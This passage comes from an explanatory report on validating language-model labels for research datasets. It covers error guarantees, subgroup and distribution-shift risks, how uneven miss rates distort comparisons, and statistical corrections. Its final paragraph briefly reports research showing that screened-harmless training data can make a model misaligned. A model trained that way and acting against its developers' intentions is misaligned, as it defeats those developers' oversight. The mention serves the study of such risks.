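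A safe order is to generate, verify and regenerate the labels, freeze them and their scores, and only then draw the sample. The team should also choose its target error rate beforehand. Dhillon and Pandeva (2025) warn in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* that choosing the error tolerance after seeing the results can invalidate such guarantees. For example, a team that finds a 5% target too expensive and switches to 7% can no longer rely on the guarantee's original probability.

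### When the experts are wrong

Both methods count a label as wrong if it differs from the expert's. If experts are wrong on 4% of items, a dataset that meets a 5% target could have up to 9% of its labels wrong. The risk is greater if the experts see the model's labels, because reviewers who see a label tend to accept it.

Random mistakes by experts usually make these methods more cautious. Most of a model's labels are correct, so random mistakes create more apparent errors than they hide. *IntroConformal*, a 2026 study of claims about images, flipped 15% of the calibration labels at random. The true error rate among accepted claims fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%, but the share of claims not accepted rose from 25% to 77%. *SCOPE* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that judge which of two answers is better. With 20% of the calibration labels flipped, the method accepted almost nothing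 in many of the tests.

Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. If the experts misread a category the same way the model does, the sample shows too few errors and the threshold becomes too lenient. *IntroConformal* mentions this risk, but its test with random flips does not measure the risk.

### Small groups and later data

Most labels in a small group can be wrong even when the error rate for the whole dataset is within the guarantee. If all of DOCKET's union labels were wrong, they would add less than 0.07 percentage points to the error rate for commenter types. Huang and colleagues found a milder case on MMLU, where the method's error rate met the 10% target overall but exceeded it on machine learning questions.

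Setting a separate threshold for each group solves this, but it requires more expert labels and reduces how many questions the model answers. To use any model labels in a group with a 5% error target, PAC labelling needs at least 59 expert labels from that group. To meet the target in ten groups at once with 95% probability, it needs at least 104 from each. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested separate thresholds on science questions. When the mix of groups changed, a single threshold exceeded the error limit for at least one group in up to 47% of trials. With separate thresholds, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

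PAC labelling covers only the dataset from which the team drew its sample. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to new items from the same distribution, using two thresholds to divide the work among a fast model, a slower reasoning model and people. On MATH-500, this cut costs by 79% compared with using only experts and kept the error rate below 5%. But the task needed little human help, since the same reasoning model got only 5.2% of these problems wrong in Huang and colleagues' tests.

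New data often differ from the old, so a threshold chosen on one dataset may miss the target error rate on another. Kotte applied thresholds from one dataset to others on which the model's error rate was above the target, and the accepted outputs missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. Balaji moved thresholds from school mathematics to other benchmarks, where they missed the target in 40 of the 45 cases in which the model's error rate on the new task was above the target and in none of the 27 in which it was below. A threshold may therefore seem to transfer well only because the new items are easier.

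Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, handle changes in the data by sampling every new batch. They label cell types on microscope slides, where the mix of cells varies between regions. For each cell, the method lists the plausible types and accepts the model's label if the list has at most one. Experts also check a random 10% of each batch. If the correct type is missing from the lists too often, the method makes the next batch's lists longer, and fewer cells skip review.

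In tests on three tissues, wrong automatic labels stayed below the target of 10% of all cells, and up to 70% of cells skipped review. The tests used labels derived from gene activity in place of expert labels. The method adjusts its lists separately for each cell type, which also protects rare types. But the guarantee applies to the running total over many batches, so a single batch can have a much higher error rate, and the team has to keep paying for the 10% sample as long as new data arrive.

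## Accurate labels that give wrong comparisons

A dataset can meet a 5% error target and still give the wrong answer to the question it was made for. Suppose researchers want to know which of two newspapers writes more about climate policy. They collect 5,000 articles from each, and 20% of the articles in each newspaper are relevant. Their pipeline never labels an irrelevant article as relevant, but it misses 10% of the relevant articles in the first newspaper and 30% in the second, perhaps because the second uses less technical language.

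| | First paper | Second paper | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Relevant articles | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Relevant articles missed | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Share labelled relevant | 18% | 14% | 16% |

The labels are 96% accurate and have a kappa of 0.86, above even the 0.80 that some authors require. Yet they make the first newspaper appear to cover climate policy more often, by four percentage points. By a standard significance test, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in ten million times. Collecting more articles would only make the false result look more certain.

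If the pipeline missed 20% of the relevant articles in both papers, the labels would still be 96% accurate, but both papers would come out at 16% and the comparison would be right. In general, let t be the true share of relevant items in a group, m the share of those that the pipeline misses, and w the share of irrelevant items that it wrongly labels as relevant. The measured share is

t(1 − m) + (1 − t)w.

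If m and w are the same in both groups, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − m − w. In any reasonable pipeline, this makes the difference smaller but doesn't change its direction. If m or w differs between groups, the errors can create a difference, hide one or reverse it. With the miss rates in the example, true shares of 20% and 22% would be measured as 18% and 15.4%.

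Fang and colleagues show in a simulation that wrong scores can still give the right result. They predicted students' performance from scores for how specific the students' goals were. With correct scores, performance rose by 0.49 for each extra point. Adding one point to every score made them all wrong but left this figure unchanged, while random errors reduced it to 0.29.

An ordinary spot-check would probably miss the problem with the newspapers. A random sample of 200 articles would contain about eight errors, two from the first newspaper and six from the second. Even if errors were equally common in both newspapers, eight errors would split at least that unevenly 29% of the time. With 500 articles from each newspaper, reviewers would find about 10 and 30 errors, a split that would rarely occur by chance. Fang and colleagues advise researchers who plan to compare subgroups to draw a separate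 human-labelled sample from each subgroup.

### How often model labels change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's result. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, including party manifestos, tweets and survey answers, that humans had already labelled. Eighteen models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, labelled the texts using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

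The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels, and counted a difference as real if it was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They counted a conclusion based on model labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

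| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where human labels showed none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed a difference that human labels showed | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Found a difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk is the average of the first row and the sum of the next two rows. It therefore gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, however many there are of each. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by 40% on average.

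High accuracy did not prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, which was to label whether girls' essays imagined a future as a housewife, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 but a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. Agreement between the human labellers did not predict this risk either.

Some of these wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's give 0.04, the conclusion changes even though the evidence is almost the same. When the human result was just short of significance, model labels made it significant in close to 70% of cases. But the risk was still substantial far from the significance threshold. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the human-label results are also estimates, but their risk figures changed little when they allowed for this. The models are also old now, so the best current ones would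 probably do better.

A researcher could usually get the answer they wanted by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference, and for 68% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. Each task had at least 90 combinations, which makes the 94% less surprising, but the figure was still 70% with only the seven best models. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing models and prompts before the analysis and reporting every combination tried.

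### Which remedies worked

Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones did little to reduce false differences, which still appeared in 30–38% of cases. Analysing only 100 human labels cut this to about 10%. Using 1,000 human labels alone reduced the overall risk to about 20%, which was lower on average than any method that used model labels.

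The 10% rate of false findings is weaker evidence for small human samples than it seems, because an analysis that rarely detects any difference will also rarely produce a false one. Even random labels produced false differences only 8% of the time. A sample of 100 texts is too small to detect most modest differences.

Two statistical corrections that combine human and model labels also greatly reduced false differences, but they missed or reversed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture did. Choosing the model that did best on the human-labelled sample, instead of always using GPT-4o, lowered the overall risk by about four points.

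### Correcting the comparison

One of the two corrections was design-based supervised learning, introduced by Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. It corrects the estimates in a regression, a calculation of how an outcome varies with other facts about each item, such as which newspaper printed an article. It has five steps:

1. A model labels every item.
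2. The team draws a random sample for experts to label. Each item's chance of selection, π, must be known and above zero, but it can differ between items.
3. A simple statistical model learns from the sample to predict the expert's label from the model's label and other known facts. The team splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a version trained on the others, so that no item influences its own prediction.
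4. The team calculates a corrected outcome for every item.
5. The team runs the regression on the corrected outcomes.

If g is the predicted label, Y the expert's label, and R is 1 for items in the sample and 0 for the rest, then

corrected outcome = g + (R/π)(Y − g).

Items outside the sample keep their predicted label. For each sampled item, the formula adds the prediction's error divided by the item's chance of selection, so that the item also represents similar items that nobody read.

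Suppose experts read 500 articles from each newspaper (π = 0.1), and the team skips the third step and uses the pipeline's own label as g. The second newspaper's sample would contain about 30 relevant articles that the pipeline missed. Each gets a corrected outcome of 0 + (1 − 0)/0.1 = 10, so they add 300 to the 700 articles already labelled relevant. This gives 1,000 out of 5,000, or 20%. The first newspaper's sample would contain about 10 missed articles, which add 100 to the 900 already labelled relevant. This also gives 20%, so the false difference disappears. With equal chances of selection and no trained predictor, this method is prediction-powered inference with λ = 1, applied to each newspaper separately.

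The correction multiplies the prediction error for each sampled item, Y − g, by 1/π, where π is the item's chance of being sampled. Averaged over all possible samples, the correction is therefore Y − g, and adding it to the prediction g gives Y. This makes the estimates unbiased in large samples however bad the model's labels are, although poor predictions make them less precise.

The correction requires each label to have a known chance, above zero, of being selected for human review. In directed review, people never see the labels that a verifier accepts, so the correction misses any errors in them. If people also read a random 5% of the accepted labels, each error they find there counts 20 times, so finding a few more or fewer would change the result considerably.

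### What the correction costs in precision

In the newspaper example, the uncorrected comparison is wrong by four points regardless of the sample. The correction removes this bias but adds uncertainty, because the result depends on which articles the experts happened to read. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for the difference between the two papers, in percentage points.

| Articles read per paper | Experts' labels alone | Corrected pipeline labels |
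|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±15.6 | ±7.6 |
| 500 | ±4.7 | ±2.3 |

The corrected estimate is about twice as precise as one based on the experts' labels alone. But with 50 articles per paper, it would still usually miss a real difference of four points.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 95% intervals computed from labels that were 90% accurate contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested the correction on real datasets, with 100 expert labels for each. In one, a model identified misinformation with 78% accuracy, and the share of misinformation estimated from its labels alone was off by nine points. With the correction, the bias was close to zero and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. For toxic language, where the model was only 57% accurate, the correction barely reduced the typical error, from 5.0 points with the expert labels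 alone to 4.9.

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues compared design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference on four datasets in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025). Both methods usually came closer to the result from a fully expert-labelled dataset than expert labels alone did, and design-based supervised learning was usually the closer of the two. But on a misinformation dataset, design-based supervised learning did worse than expert labels alone at every sample size, and they could not find out why. They used at least 200 expert labels because the methods were unstable with fewer.

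This is hard to reconcile fully with Baumann and colleagues' finding that human labels alone did best on average. Part of the explanation may be that they counted changes in significance instead of measuring distance from the right answer, and included samples of as few as 25 human labels.

With newer models, the bias can be smaller than the uncertainty the correction adds. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on two tasks with clear contrasts. The table gives typical errors in the estimated group differences, in percentage points.

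| | Model labels alone | Human labels alone | Design-based supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on different platforms (300 comments read by people) | 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Types of protest by year and region (450 human labels) | 3.5 | 5.2 | 4.3 |

For the protests, the uncorrected labels came closest. A team without full human labels can't know which of these cases applies, and only the corrected error shrinks as people read more items. Wang and Li also found a simple way to improve the correction, which is to ask the model for the probability of each category and use those probabilities instead of a single label. This lowered the typical error by 0.6% to 4% for all three models on all three datasets.

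### When the human labels are wrong or missing

The correction moves the estimates towards those the human labels would give, even when those labels are wrong. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) simulated two coders who made mistakes, often on the same difficult items. Using the coders' combined labels for the correction left a large bias in the estimated regression slope, and none of the 95% intervals contained the true value of 1.

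Their solution is to have an expert settle the labels for a random part of the coders' sample and to apply the correction twice, first using the expert's labels to correct the coders' and then using the coders' to correct the model's. When the coders' labels were informative, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the items the expert had settled. The expert can concentrate on disagreements but must also see some items on which the coders agreed, so a review like the tutoring study's, which covered only disagreements, would not be enough.

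Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, replace the human sample with labels from at least three models. Their method estimates each model's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the models, then uses those rates to correct the regression. It assumes that the models' errors are independent given the true label and measured features of the text, such as its difficulty. Models can therefore share errors on difficult texts, but a shared misreading of the codebook could still bias the result. With more than three models, a statistical test can detect some violations of the assumption.

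Hansen (2026), of the US Federal Reserve, proposes a different method in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*. Hansen argues that human labels are often too subjective to serve as a standard, and cites an estimate that 33–46% of crowd workers use language models for their tasks. A model labels a text, for example as positive economic news, and then writes many new texts from that label. The method rejects the label if the new texts are much less similar in meaning to the original than texts written from a correct label would be.

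The model first has to pass two tests. When it labels its own generated texts, it must return the label it started from, and texts written from different labels must differ clearly in meaning. Hansen notes that a model that swaps positive and negative when labelling and swaps them back when writing would still go unnoticed, but considers this very unlikely. A more ordinary mistake might also go unnoticed. If a codebook defines a category narrowly and the model uses the everyday meaning both when labelling and when writing, its texts could resemble the original even though the label is wrong. The method also doesn't estimate how error rates differ between groups, so it can't replace the human sample in a comparison like that of the two newspapers.

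Free software makes the corrections fairly easy to apply. Fang and colleagues recommend packages including *dsl* for R, which handles errors in both outcomes and explanatory variables, and *ppi_py* for Python, which handles errors in outcomes. But of 85 papers in Baumann and colleagues' literature review that recommended language models for labelling, 48 did not address validation.

### Labels used to train a model

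These corrections improve estimates but don't change the individual labels, so they don't help a team that wants to train a classifier on the labels. A classifier trained on the newspaper labels would probably learn to miss more relevant articles in the second paper too. Checking individual items can also fail to reveal what a whole dataset does to a model. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can look harmless when screened and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers did not want.
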